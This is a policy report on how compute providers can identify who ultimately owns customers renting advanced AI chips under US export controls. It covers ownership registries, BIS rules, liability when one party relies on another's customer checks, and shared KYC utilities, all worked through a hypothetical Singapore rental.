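The decision would depend on evidence of who owns the company, which the company may not have. Its founders can hand over their own papers, but only the fund's manager knows who the investors are. BIS could let the manager send it the names directly, so that neither the founders nor the Malaysian operator would see them. This would give a legitimate fund that values privacy a way to cooperate. If the manager still refuses, BIS can leave the company off the list without accusing it of wrongdoing, and the operator would have to treat it like any other customer with unexplained owners.

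Even a strong application might not be worth making for this order, because under the Emirati timetable a decision and notification could take 35 days, more than a third of the three-month rental. Approval makes more sense if the company expects to rent repeatedly. BIS could approve it for a year, with a limit of perhaps 1,600 chips. The next operator would then only have to confirm that the customer was the listed company, that the order fit within the limit, and that the approval had not expired. For the limit to work, BIS would also have to know how many chips the company was already renting elsewhere.

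## Can providers use government ownership registries to find out who is behind a customer?

In the Singapore order, the founders may not know who invested in the fund, the fund's manager prefers not to say, and the operator cannot make anyone answer. If the law had already made the investors identify themselves in a government registry of beneficial owners, the operator could look them up there instead of asking.

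The operator would probably learn little from these registries. Each covers only one country's companies, many are closed to businesses other than banks, and the American one is due to lose most of its contents by February 2027. Registries also use different ownership tests from export rules, so even an accurate and complete entry can omit the information BIS needs.

### Why the same 40% stake passes some tests and fails others

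Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 60% of the fund, and one man owns all of that company. Suppose also that the US government has put the company on its restricted-party lists.

The man holds 60% of a 40% stake, or 24%, so he falls just short of the 25% test for US banks. The bank must also name one controlling person, but that would normally be the founder who runs the company.

Britain sets its threshold at more than 25% but counts indirect stakes differently, treating anyone with a majority stake in a company as holding everything that company holds. The man has a majority of the Shanghai company, which has a majority of the fund, so he would count as holding the fund's whole 40%. If the renter were British, it would have to name him.

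The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties together own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly. The fund would count as sanctioned because the Shanghai company owns most of it, but the fund's 40% stake is too small to bring the Singapore company under sanctions.

Under the November 2026 rule, the license requirement depends on who the ultimate parent is, and a 40% stake does not by itself determine that. If dozens of employees own the other 60%, or if the fund can appoint most of the directors, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might well treat the Shanghai company as the parent. If two founders hold the rest and vote together, it probably would not. In either case, BIS expects the chip supplier to inquire about the stake.

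| Test | How it measures the stake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US bank rules, 25% or more | 60% of 40%, or 24% | Misses the man in Shanghai |
| UK register, more than 25% or control | The fund's whole 40% | Would name him if the renter were British |
| US sanctions rules, 50% or more | The fund's whole 40%, plus the stakes of other sanctioned parties | Misses the stake unless other sanctioned parties hold another 10% |
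| License requirement in the November 2026 rule | Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Depends on who controls the renter |
| Due diligence under the November 2026 rule | Any ownership or control | Catches the stake |

### BIS's own 50% rule

Until September 2025, BIS generally applied Entity List restrictions only to the companies it had named. A listed company could set up a legally separate subsidiary, and exporters could usually sell to it unless it was also listed. That month BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains that BIS modeled the ownership test on the sanctions rule. Listed parties' stakes are added together, so two listed companies with 30% and 20% reach the threshold. Control without ownership does not count, although a listed party's board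 seats may justify a closer look.

If listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply, even if they come from the owner with the smaller stake, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Under the rule, exporters could also no longer rely on the government's combined screening list, which does not name unlisted affiliates. They would have to investigate their customers' ownership themselves or pay someone else to do it.

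BIS suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports. BIS has since extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS neither withdrew nor revised the rule, which will take effect again after that date unless the agency takes further action.

It is less clear whether exporters must still act on the rule's red flag about foreign companies with a listed part-owner. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that they must. That is hard to reconcile with BIS's decision to suspend the red flag entry in 2025, and the firm's list of regulations that the extension amends includes the part containing the red flags. An operator would be sensible to ask about the stake anyway, because the November 2026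 rule gives its supplier a separate reason to want the answer.

Even if the Affiliates Rule returns, it will not cover American companies, including a Delaware subsidiary that a listed Chinese company owns outright. The November 2026 rule would still apply if the subsidiary rented enough compute abroad, because its ultimate parent is in China, but the operator would first have to find out who the parent is.

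### The American registry

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to make it easier to find out who owns a company. Most states do not ask who owns a company when someone forms it. Banks collect some owners' names, but they do not routinely send them to the government. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Access and Safeguards* (2023) describes how investigators often had to open a grand jury investigation and work out whom to subpoena, and sometimes found that nobody had recorded the owners.

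The act required companies to report to FinCEN anyone who owned at least 25% of them or exercised substantial control. It applied to companies formed in the United States and foreign companies registered to do business there, but exempted large operating companies, banks and many investment funds, among others. Companies had to give each owner's full legal name, date of birth, current address and the number of an identity document such as a passport, or an identifier the owner had obtained from FinCEN. Newer companies also had to report whoever filed the papers that created them. Reporting began in 2024 and covered nearly 33 million companies, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*.

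The Singapore company would not have appeared in the registry unless it had registered to do business in the United States. Many foreign customers that rent chips remotely would have no reason to do that.

### Could a cloud company ever have searched it?

No compute provider could have searched the registry under the act as Congress wrote it. Federal agencies could search it for national security, intelligence or law enforcement purposes if they gave a brief justification for each search. State and local investigators needed a court's authorization. FinCEN first proposed requiring them to submit a copy of a court order, but dropped the requirement after they objected to the delay. Foreign officials had to go through a federal agency. The only private companies that could request information were financial institutions with customer due diligence duties, and they needed the customer's consent.

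FinCEN's *Small Entity Compliance Guide for Beneficial Ownership Information Access and Safeguards Requirements* (2024) explains that a financial institution could use beneficial ownership data to comply with national security laws that made it reasonably necessary to identify a customer's owners. The 2024 cloud proposal would have given compute providers a similar duty. But cloud companies are not financial institutions, so Congress would probably have had to amend the act to give them access.

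Providers could not have obtained the information secondhand either. Bank employees could share it with colleagues who needed it for the same task and with the bank's supervisors, but needed FinCEN's permission to share it with anyone else. Anyone who knowingly disclosed it without authorization risked a fine of up to $250,000 and five years in prison. Banks were in the last group due to receive access, and none had it when FinCEN published its guide in February 2024.

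BIS was much better placed because it is a federal agency that investigates export violations. If the Shanghai group had rented chips through a Delaware company, BIS could probably have looked up the owner, while the operator could not. The registry was therefore better suited to a system in which the government assesses ownership than to one in which providers do.

### What remains of the registry

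Court rulings blocked and revived the reporting duty around the turn of 2025. In March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not penalize American companies or citizens for failing to report. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), an interim rule, then exempted companies formed in the United States and let foreign companies leave American owners out of their reports.

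FinCEN made the exemptions final in August 2026, but foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. American companies had already filed about 15 million reports. FinCEN also announced that it would delete the information US persons had filed. The deletion covers information received before February 11, 2027, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Ends Corporate Transparency Act Requirement For U.S. Persons* (2026).

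Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27, 2026, to overturn the exemptions and stop the deletion, as National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026) reports. They say fewer than 30,000 of more than 32 million companies must still report. They argue that those companies can avoid reporting by doing their US business through a US subsidiary, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting* (2026). Two local prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, have filed a separate suit.

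The Treasury's main argument is that the change would save businesses billions of dollars a year. It also said that indiscriminate collection would not give investigators very valuable information. The prosecutors reply that investigators cannot know in advance which companies will matter. For compute, both sides have a point. Almost none of those 32 million companies will ever rent 758 advanced chips, so collecting the owners of all of them is an expensive way to find the few that do. But a front company may exist for only a few months, and an investigator who starts asking after the rental ends will learn the owner's name too late to stop the rental.

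The Corporate Transparency Act itself remains law. An appeals court upheld it in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision on October 5, 2026, according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026). The government acknowledged in court that a later administration could restore the reporting duty with a new rule, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026). If FinCEN has deleted the old reports by then, companies would have to file them again.

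### Britain's open register

Britain, by contrast, lets anyone in the world search its company ownership records for free, so a Malaysian operator could check a British customer in a few minutes. Since 2016 most British companies have had to report their "people with significant control" to Companies House, the national company registrar. The term covers people who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise have significant influence or control. Each entry gives the person's name, nationality, country of residence, month and year of birth, and the size of the stake within a broad band.

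The register is still awkward to use for export control because it generally lists a corporate owner only if that owner is subject to similar disclosure rules, as another British company would be. If a private company in Shanghai owned the British renter, the entry would omit that company and name the person who controls it. The license requirement depends on where the parent company is headquartered, but the operator might learn only that a Chinese citizen living in Singapore controls its customer.

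For years Companies House had little power to question what companies filed. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 let it query and reject suspicious information and introduced identity checks. Since November 18, 2025, new directors and new people with significant control have had to prove who they are, and existing ones were given about a year to do so. They can do this online with a document such as a passport, or through an authorized agent such as an accountant or a firm that sets up companies.

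These checks should remove invented people from the register, but they do not establish that a verified person owns the shares. Someone who lends his name to the real owner can pass with his own passport.

### Europe and Singapore

In 2015 the European Union required its members to set up central ownership registers, and in 2018 it required them to open the registers to the public. On November 22, 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the public access requirement in a case from Luxembourg. It held that letting anyone see the data seriously interfered with owners' rights to privacy and data protection in a way that was neither strictly necessary nor proportionate. Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, closed their registers to the public within days.

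The court accepted that some outsiders, including journalists, civil society groups and a company's likely business partners, have a legitimate interest in the data. An EU directive adopted in 2024 wrote this into law, but it includes business partners only if they want to avoid a link to money laundering, the crimes behind it or terrorist financing. A cloud company could try to qualify as a business partner, but it would have trouble if its real concern was American export controls, which are not obviously covered.

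In Singapore, anyone can buy a company profile that lists directors and shareholders, so the operator could confirm that the fund holds 40%. A separate central register lists the individuals behind large shareholders, but only public agencies can search it.

| Registry | Companies covered | Who may search it | Could the Malaysian operator use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Since 2025, only foreign companies registered to do business there, and only their foreign owners | Government agencies; banks under a plan FinCEN had not carried out by February 2024 | No |
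| United Kingdom | Most companies formed there | Anyone | Yes |
| EU countries | Companies formed in each country | Authorities, businesses with anti-money-laundering duties, and people with a legitimate interest | Perhaps, with a good enough reason |
| Singapore | Most companies registered there | Public agencies | No |

### How accurate are the entries?

In 2018, the campaign group Global Witness searched the British register's records of more than four million companies for suspicious patterns. In *The Companies We Keep*, it reported about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two, and five people who together supposedly controlled more than 6,000 companies. About 335,000 companies declared that they had no owner who met the register's criteria. Over 10,000 named a foreign company as their owner, although the rules rarely allow this.

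Some of these entries are innocent. A company with five equal shareholders has nobody above 25% and can truthfully report no one, and many of the infants are probably typing errors. The analysis also predates the identity checks, which should catch most of the impossible birth dates. But the analysis could detect only entries that looked odd. It would miss a customer that falsely names a plausible adult who has never owned a share, so the figures do not show how often the register is wrong about the companies that matter most.

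*Global Shell Games* (2014), by the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman, provides better evidence on deliberate concealment. It describes field experiments on firms that set up companies for clients. Posing as consultants who wanted to incorporate confidentially, the researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries. They randomly varied the emails, so that some came from a low-risk country while others suggested corruption or terrorist financing, and recorded whether each firm asked for identity documents. International standards required the firms to identify the real owner.

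Among the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for none. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the international rules in an email did not make firms more careful, but offering extra money to avoid the paperwork made them much less careful.

The researchers measured replies to emails, not completed sales, and some firms might have asked for documents later. The experiments also took place in the early 2010s, before most ownership registries existed. Still, these firms often prepare the filings that registries depend on, and in Britain some can now carry out the identity checks as authorized agents. If a registry accepts their work without auditing it, a customer that paid for secrecy could get an official-looking entry. The result for extra payments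 also suggests that operators might be less strict with customers that bring in millions of dollars.

### What a registry could do for a provider

Searching an open registry could replace some of a provider's routine work. The provider can confirm that a company exists, who its directors are and which large owners it has declared. It could also compare the customer's answers with the company's official filings. If the founders claim to own the whole company but the public record shows a fund with 40%, the provider has a warning sign and a specific question to ask. To avoid such a mismatch, a lying customer would have to tell the registrar the same lie, and in Britain a false filing is a crime.

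Even an accurate registry may not list an investor with 24%, or an agreement that lets a minority investor block decisions. No registry records whom the customer is training a model for. Ownership chains also cross borders, so an operator that found the fund in Singapore's records would have to search again in the country where the fund is registered, under that country's rules on access.

A provider also cannot rely on the register entry alone. EU law bars banks from doing so, and a compute provider that copies a false entry may still be held responsible for the mistake. Since 2020, British banks, lawyers and accountants have had to tell Companies House when its records conflict with what they learn about a client. Extending this duty to large compute providers would cost little and would help the next company that searches the register.

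Where registries are closed, the government could search them on a provider's behalf. Congress originally wanted banks to use FinCEN's registry to confirm what their customers had told them, and the same idea could work for compute without letting providers browse anyone's records. For an order above 12,000,000 TPP, the operator would send BIS the names of the owners the customer had listed. BIS would check the names against the registries it could reach, ask allied governments about the rest, and tell the operator whether the names matched, conflicted or did not appear. As with an approved-customer list, the operator would get a result without seeing the evidence, so owners would not have to show their passports to the operator.

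BIS would have to ask Singapore's government about the Singapore company, and that government could check the company's declared controllers. The fund's investors might appear only in another country's registry, or in none. In that case, BIS would still need the fund's manager to name them, and it could check his list against any registry entries that existed.

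## When may a provider rely on another party's check, and who answers for a mistake?

The reseller in the Singapore order has a file on the company, with its registration papers, copies of the founders' passports and a signed statement about its owners. The Malaysian operator would rather use that file than ask the same questions again. The law determines whether the operator may do so, and who is responsible if the file is wrong.

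A provider can outsource its customer checks or rely on a check another company has already made. If it outsources them, it hires a firm to carry them out and remains fully responsible for them. If it relies on another company's check, that company made the check for its own purposes, usually because the customer was already its client. Responsibility may then move to that company, but in most countries it stays with the provider.

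A safe harbor gives an operator a defense after something has gone wrong. Lawmakers can provide one whether the operator relies on another party's check or does its own.

### How the bank rules divide responsibility

The US customer identification rule for banks, 31 CFR 1020.220, has a reliance clause in paragraph (a)(6). A bank can rely on another financial institution, including an affiliate, for any of its identification procedures if it meets these conditions:

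- The customer has or is opening an account with the other institution, or has a similar formal business relationship with it.
- The reliance is reasonable under the circumstances.
- Federal rules require the other institution to have an anti-money-laundering program, and a federal functional regulator, such as the Federal Reserve or the Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates it.
- The other institution signs a contract requiring it to certify every year that it has implemented its program and that it or its agent will carry out the specified procedures.

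When the Treasury and the bank regulators issued the rule in 2003, they said they would not hold a bank responsible for the other institution's failure if the bank could show that its reliance was reasonable and that it had the contract and certifications. The clause's safe harbor does not cover a bank that merely hires a vendor to check passports. A parallel clause covers identifying beneficial owners, but neither clause relieves a bank of its duty to monitor accounts and report suspicious activity.

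Under Recommendation 17, the Financial Action Task Force's international standard on reliance, countries may let a financial institution rely on a third party to identify the customer and its beneficial owners and to establish the purpose of the relationship. The institution must obtain that information immediately and be satisfied that it can get copies of the documents without delay when it asks. It must also be satisfied that the third party is supervised and has measures in place to follow the rules, and it must consider the risks of the country where the third party is based. Even if it does all this, the institution remains ultimately responsible for the checks.

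The European Union's rule is similar. Article 25 of its 2015 anti-money-laundering directive lets member countries permit reliance for the same tasks but leaves ultimate responsibility with the relying firm. The directive also generally prohibits reliance on firms in countries that the EU considers high-risk. A regulation that applies from July 10, 2027 keeps responsibility with the relying firm and also limits outsourcing. A firm will be able to pay someone else to collect documents, but it will have to decide for itself how risky a customer is and whether to accept that customer.

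The rules probably differ because of whom each regulator can punish. American regulators can release the relying bank from responsibility because a federal agency can examine and fine the other institution. The international standard has to work when a bank in one country relies on a firm in another. The bank's supervisor usually has no power over the foreign firm, so if responsibility moved to that firm, it might become impossible to hold anyone responsible for a mistake.

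Compute looks more like the international case. The reseller is in Singapore, the operator is in Malaysia, and no agency supervises either company's customer checks as bank regulators supervise a bank's. Copying the American clause into a compute rule would do little at first, because it would let providers rely on hardly any resellers.

FinCEN's November 2026 proposal to let banks obtain ownership information from third parties doesn't fill this gap, because it wouldn't release banks from responsibility for that information.

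### Resellers and exemptions in the 2024 proposal

The 2024 cloud proposal would have made US providers responsible for policing their foreign resellers. A provider could have kept doing business with a foreign reseller only if the reseller had its own customer identification program, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024). Providers and resellers would have had up to a year to set up their programs.

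Slack and colleagues write that if Commerce had asked for a copy of a reseller's program, the provider would have had 10 business days to produce it. If the provider found evidence that the reseller had no program, or evidence of malicious cyber activity, it would have had to report the malicious activity and end its dealings with the noncompliant reseller within 30 days.

The proposal made the provider responsible for whether a reseller had a program, but it is less clear who would have been responsible if a reseller with a program was fooled. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) lists supplying a foreign customer "without complete compliance" among the possible violations. On a strict reading, a provider could have broken the rule because of a foreign reseller's mistake that it never saw. If the provider only had to act on evidence of a problem, it would have had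 little reason to look for any, since an audit that found one might have forced it to drop its best reseller within a month.

The proposal, as quoted by Miller & Chevalier, would have let a small reseller "reference, use, rely on, or adopt" its provider's program by agreement instead of writing its own. This would save a small company the cost of drafting procedures, but someone would still have to apply them to each customer. If the provider does that work, the arrangement is close to outsourcing, and the reseller should remain responsible for giving the provider accurate information.

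A provider could also have avoided the identification duty through an exemption. Trump's 2021 executive order let the Commerce Secretary exempt a provider, or a particular type of account or customer, after consulting the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. One ground for exemption was following good security practices that deterred abuse. The 2024 proposal turned this into a formal program. The provider would have had to show that it, or its foreign reseller, had policies for identifying, detecting and responding to red flags, then keep the program up to date and notify Commerce about it every year.

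This exemption would have gone further than a safe harbor, because it would have removed the provider's duty to identify its customers, leaving no failure to defend. In return, the government would have got better monitoring, which helps against hackers but not with chip controls, because an exempt provider could have excellent security without knowing who owned its customers.

### No clear safe harbor in the November 2026 rule

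The November 2026 rule makes chip suppliers depend on data centers' checks but gives suppliers no formal right to rely on those checks. In the passage that National Law Review (2026) quotes, a missing answer counts against the supplier, but a supplier that did get "sufficient information" receives no matching presumption in its favor.

A supplier with good records still has some protection. BIS can usually impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew it was breaking the rules, but the data center control applies only if the supplier has knowledge. A supplier that collected convincing ownership papers, asked sensible questions and was deceived could argue that it had no knowledge and therefore needed no license. But it would be making that argument after the chips had shipped, and BIS has never defined "sufficient."

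The separate license requirement for Malaysia and the other listed countries has no such knowledge test. If a supplier ships without a license because a distributor wrongly told it that the buyer had an American parent company, the supplier's good faith might reduce the penalty but would not make the shipment lawful.

It is also unclear how directly the rule binds the data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule includes data centers among the companies that must perform "robust due diligence" as part of complying with the new control, but the detailed expectations about records concern what the supplier gets from the data center. An operator that has bought all the chips it needs might reasonably wonder which expectations apply to it.

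Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators' existing capacity contracts may not entitle them to the information they now need. The operator might have to amend its contract with the reseller, which would then have to amend its own contracts with customers. Until then, a reseller can refuse to share its files without breaching its contract.

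Banks have started asking similar questions to protect themselves. The Insider's *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии*, a Russian-language article citing Bloomberg, reports that Citigroup, Standard Chartered and the three largest Singaporean banks asked clients in the region who uses their chips and required proof that the clients follow the new rule. The banks began with companies that buy chips and rent out the computing power. Lenders also froze work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips meant for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

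These banks can refuse a loan, so an operator may answer them more fully than it would answer a chip supplier. But their approval would not protect the supplier or the operator from BIS. A bank wants to be repaid and stay out of trouble, so it may accept a customer mix that BIS would not.

### An illustrative calculation

A small example shows how liability affects the amount of checking a company buys. The order is worth $8,640,000, as in the Singapore case at 2023 prices, and the penalty is twice that, or $17,280,000. The other numbers are invented. Under the emergency powers law behind the 2024 proposal, the maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. Actual penalties are often much lower.

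Suppose one in 100 orders like this one would lead to a penalty, because the customer had a hidden parent company in a restricted country, if the operator accepted the reseller's file without further checks. The expected penalty is then $172,800. For $5,000 the operator can search company registries and commercial databases, which miss 60% of hidden parents. For $40,000 it can hire investigators, who miss 20%. The last three columns of the table show the cost of the check plus the remaining expected penalty.

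| Check the operator buys | Cost | Hidden parents missed | Operator bears the whole penalty | Operator bears a quarter | Operator bears none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the reseller's file | $0 | 100% | $172,800 | $43,200 | **$0** |
| Search registries and databases | $5,000 | 60% | $108,680 | **$30,920** | $5,000 |
| Hire investigators | $40,000 | 20% | **$74,560** | $48,640 | $40,000 |

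The cheapest choice in each case is in bold. An operator that bears the whole penalty hires investigators, and two of every ten customers with hidden parents get through. If it bears a quarter of the penalty, it buys the database search and six get through. If it has no liability, it accepts the file and all ten get through. On these numbers, the operator hires investigators only if it bears more than about 51% of the penalty.

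Weak enforcement has the same effect as reduced liability. If the government caught half as many violations, so that one order in 200 ended in a penalty, even a fully liable operator would buy only the database search.

Even under full liability, the parties need not all repeat the same work. Suppose the reseller has already paid for investigators and the operator knows it. The operator's expected penalty is then $34,560, and a second investigation would cost more than it saved, so the operator would add only the $5,000 search. This assumes that the second check catches the usual share of what the first missed, which is optimistic if both depend on the same fund manager's word. The example also leaves out the operator's option of refusing the customer.

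### The moral hazard objection

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the consequences of a mistake. Critics of reliance can fairly argue that an operator protected by a reseller's certificate has no reason to check whether the certificate is true. Customers with something to hide would look for the reseller that asks the fewest questions, and its certificate would then protect everyone further along the chain. In the field experiments on firms that set up companies, offering extra money made the firms much less careful, so a reseller's certificate may be least reliable when the customer pays the most.

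Supporters of reliance would answer that the liability has only moved from the operator to the reseller, and the incentive to check has moved with it. The American bank rule depends on this reasoning, which makes sense between two large banks but is much less convincing for a small reseller. If the reseller in the example has only $500,000 in assets, that is the most it can lose from a $17,280,000 penalty. Its expected loss is then $5,000 an order, and the $5,000 database search would save it only $2,000. It would do better to check nothing and close down if the government caught it.

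**Audits.** An outside auditor could test a sample of the reseller's files. The 2024 proposal asked for comments on whether to require audits by providers or third parties, and Katten recommends that data center operators reserve audit rights in their contracts. But the company under audit often chooses and pays the auditor, which weakens the check. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

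Auditors of compute resellers could work on the same terms, with resellers paying into a common pool. The gains would probably be smaller, though, because establishing who controls a fund is harder than remeasuring a chimney.

The government could decide whose checks providers may rely on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this for chips when it lets foundries use approved packaging companies as a source for a chip's technical parameters. Its January 2026 licensing rule for lower-performance chips going to China also has independent laboratories test the chips before export. But to screen the people who will use the chips remotely, BIS relies on a condition that the buyer itself run "rigorous" customer checks. If the government approved customer checkers, someone would have to certify ownership investigators and remove the bad ones, and a shared checking service would need similar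 supervision.

**Shared liability.** The law could make the operator and the reseller each responsible for the whole penalty, and let whichever pays recover a share from the other. This is better than giving each a fixed fraction. In the example, an operator that bore a fixed half would stop at the database search. If it might have to pay the whole penalty, it would want to do its own check or deal with a reseller that could afford to reimburse it. This would put small resellers at a disadvantage, because operators would prefer large ones or demand insurance.

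A safe harbor should end when the provider learns something that casts doubt on the check. The American bank clause works this way because it protects a bank only while its reliance is reasonable. A compute rule should also treat a missing answer as a red flag. Otherwise, providers would be safest relying on resellers that never record anything suspicious.

These remedies suit some tasks better than others. A reseller can establish that a company exists and that its directors are real people, and an auditor can check this later from the documents, so giving the operator full protection for relying on that work would be reasonable. Ownership by an undisclosed fund is much harder to establish, and an operator that could rely on the reseller's check of ownership would have no reason to press for the investors' names. BIS is still taking comments on the November 2026 rule and could adopt this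 split for chip suppliers and operators when it revises the rule.

### The Singapore order along the chain

Suppose the Shanghai company can use its 60% stake in the fund to appoint most of the Singapore company's directors. BIS would then regard the Shanghai company as the ultimate parent. The founders sign a statement that no restricted-country company controls the Singapore company. The reseller files it, the operator accepts the reseller's summary, and the chip supplier accepts the operator's description of its checks. The chips ship on an ordinary license for Malaysia.

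| Rule | Could the operator rely on the reseller's file? | Who answers if the parent was hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| American bank clause, applied to compute | No, because no federal regulator supervises the reseller | The operator |
| International and EU bank rules, applied to compute | Only if someone supervised the reseller's checks | The operator, in either case |
| 2024 cloud proposal, if the operator were American-owned | Partly, because the reseller would need its own identification program | The reseller for its own checks; the operator if it kept a reseller without a program, and perhaps for more |
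| November 2026 rule | It may use the file as evidence, with no clear safe harbor | The supplier or the operator, if it had knowledge |

The last row leaves out the reseller. The license requirement applies to the hardware, and the reseller only sells time on hardware that someone else owns. Export rules separately prohibit causing or helping with a violation, so a reseller that knew the truth would be at risk. A reseller that asked few questions would be much harder to punish, although it is closer to the customer than anyone else in the chain.

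Suppose that six weeks into the rental, an account manager at the reseller learns that the Shanghai company has replaced two directors. The operator needs a license if it knows about the parent, but nobody has told it. Katten's suggested contract terms would help, since they include a ban on restricted-country use and resale and a right to suspend service. The operator should add a duty to report changes of control within a few days. Without that duty, the reseller can keep quiet until the rental ends, and the operator will not have the knowledge that BIS would need to prove.

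A bank's check could also have missed the Shanghai connection. If the Singapore company had an account with a large American bank, the bank could have followed its rules and still recorded no one from Shanghai, because the man behind the Shanghai company holds only 24% by the bank's method of counting. An operator that relied on the bank would have a correct file on a customer that needed a license, and no one would have made a mistake to answer for.

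## Could all providers share one check of each customer?

A provider can check a customer thoroughly and still miss a violation if the customer also buys from another provider. A single shared check would save repeated work, but it would reveal the customer's total purchases only if providers also shared what each had sold to that customer.

### The order split in two

Suppose the Shanghai company controls the Singapore company through the fund, and the Singapore company rents 400 H200s from the Malaysian operator and 400 from a competitor in the same city. Each operator supplies 6,332,800 TPP, a little over half the threshold in the November 2026 rule, so their combined total exceeds it.

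The rule does not seem to add together the compute a customer buys from two separate providers. It counts compute at one data center or across "linked" ones, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes as facilities whose networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Two competitors would not normally do any of this. An operator with two linked sites would have to add up the compute at both, so the rule catches a customer that splits its order between them.

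The answer is less clear if the customer connects the two clusters itself. A developer could run a single job across both sites over a leased line, and the sites might then count as linked even though neither operator connected them. An operator unaware of the connection would probably lack the knowledge that the license requirement depends on.

The older control on chips supplied "for" a restricted-country company uses a majority test, which gives customers a different reason to split orders. An order of 400 chips takes up 80% of a data center with 500 chips but only 20% of one with 2,000, so a careful customer would divide its order among large operators. US export rules prohibit actions taken with intent to evade them, so splitting the order may be illegal, but the rules can be enforced only if someone notices the split.

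Splitting work between providers has technical drawbacks, which help deter it for the largest training runs. Egan and Heim point out that developers prefer one big cluster to chips scattered across several data centers, because training needs fast connections between chips. They expected most customers to be either far below a frontier-scale threshold or well above it, with few in between. The deterrent is much weaker at around 750 chips. Running a finished model for users is easy to divide between sites, and so are many small experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the training run itself.

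### One file for many firms

A KYC utility is a shared service that checks a customer once and shares the result with many companies. The customer sends its documents to the utility, which compares them with official records, puts them in a standard format and keeps them up to date. Providers then buy the file instead of each asking the customer for the same documents.

The savings from a shared utility depend on how many providers each customer uses. If 300 customers each rent from three operators, the operators would buy 900 registry and database searches without a utility and 300 with one. At the hypothetical $5,000 per search from the liability example, that saves at most $3 million, which has to cover the utility's staff and software and the work of connecting it to every operator's systems. Banks have far more customers, and they still found it hard to make utilities cover their costs.

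The clearest case is in the Nordic countries, where companies complained of time-consuming requests for information from many banks in many formats, according to Nordea's *Nordic banks to explore common KYC joint venture* (2018). In May 2019, six large banks notified the European Commission that they would jointly control a new company to gather and check customer information. The Commission had approved it by July, and the banks planned to launch it in 2020, according to Nordea's *The collaboration of six Nordic banks results in a joint KYC company* (2019).

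The company, later named Invidem, called itself a "clearing house for KYC information." According to BIIA, an association for the business information industry, it collected data from company registries, stock exchanges and the customers themselves, then sold verified files to banks. It hoped to sell later to insurers and law firms. The service finally opened in September 2021, and its chief executive called the issues "incredibly complex" in RegTech Analyst's *Invidem launches KYC services in the Nordics*. In April 2022, The Paypers reported that a Swedish fund manager had become Invidem's first client that was not an owner.

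Invidem's owners apparently decided to close it later that year, probably because it had too few buyers to cover the cost of a common standard. Vixio's *KYC Utilities* describes agreeing on that standard as costly and difficult. It also cites an estimate by the consultancy Capgemini that sharing files can save up to half the cost of collecting KYC data, but calls such calculations tenuous.

Banks in Singapore gave up sooner on a shared utility for corporate customers, which they had worked on with the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator. In November 2018 the regulator's head, Ravi Menon, said the project had stopped because it would cost more than expected. Singapore has had more success with Myinfo Business, a government service through which a company can agree to have its official records sent directly to a firm it wants to deal with. The reseller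 in Singapore could perhaps use it to collect the Singapore company's registered details.

The Swift KYC Registry, which opened in December 2014, has lasted much longer. Swift runs the messaging network for international payments between banks, many of which hold accounts for one another and must check one another. Each member fills in a standard file, Swift's staff check it for completeness and accuracy, and the member decides who may see it. Thousands of banks have joined. A bank has two reasons to take part, because it avoids answering the same questions hundreds of times and it needs other banks' files. Renters of compute don't check their operators in this way, and competing operators rent little from each other.

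India made participation compulsory. Its Central KYC Records Registry began operating in 2016, and financial institutions must file a record for each new customer, who receives a 14-digit number. The registry began covering companies in 2021. Early fees were around one rupee per record, far less than a private utility would have to charge. But compulsory filing did not guarantee good records. Banks often kept asking customers for documents they had already submitted elsewhere, and in 2025 the government promised a revamped registry.

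| Utility | Who had to take part | Cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invidem, Nordic countries | Nobody; six banks owned it | The owners paid for a common standard and sold files to users | Launched in 2021, apparently closed after about a year |
| Singapore's corporate utility | Nobody | Higher than the banks expected | Abandoned in 2018, before launch |
| Swift KYC Registry | Nobody, but members need one another's files | Members can upload and share their own files for free | Running since 2014 |
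| India's central registry | Financial institutions, by law | Around one rupee per record at first | Running since 2016, with complaints about quality |

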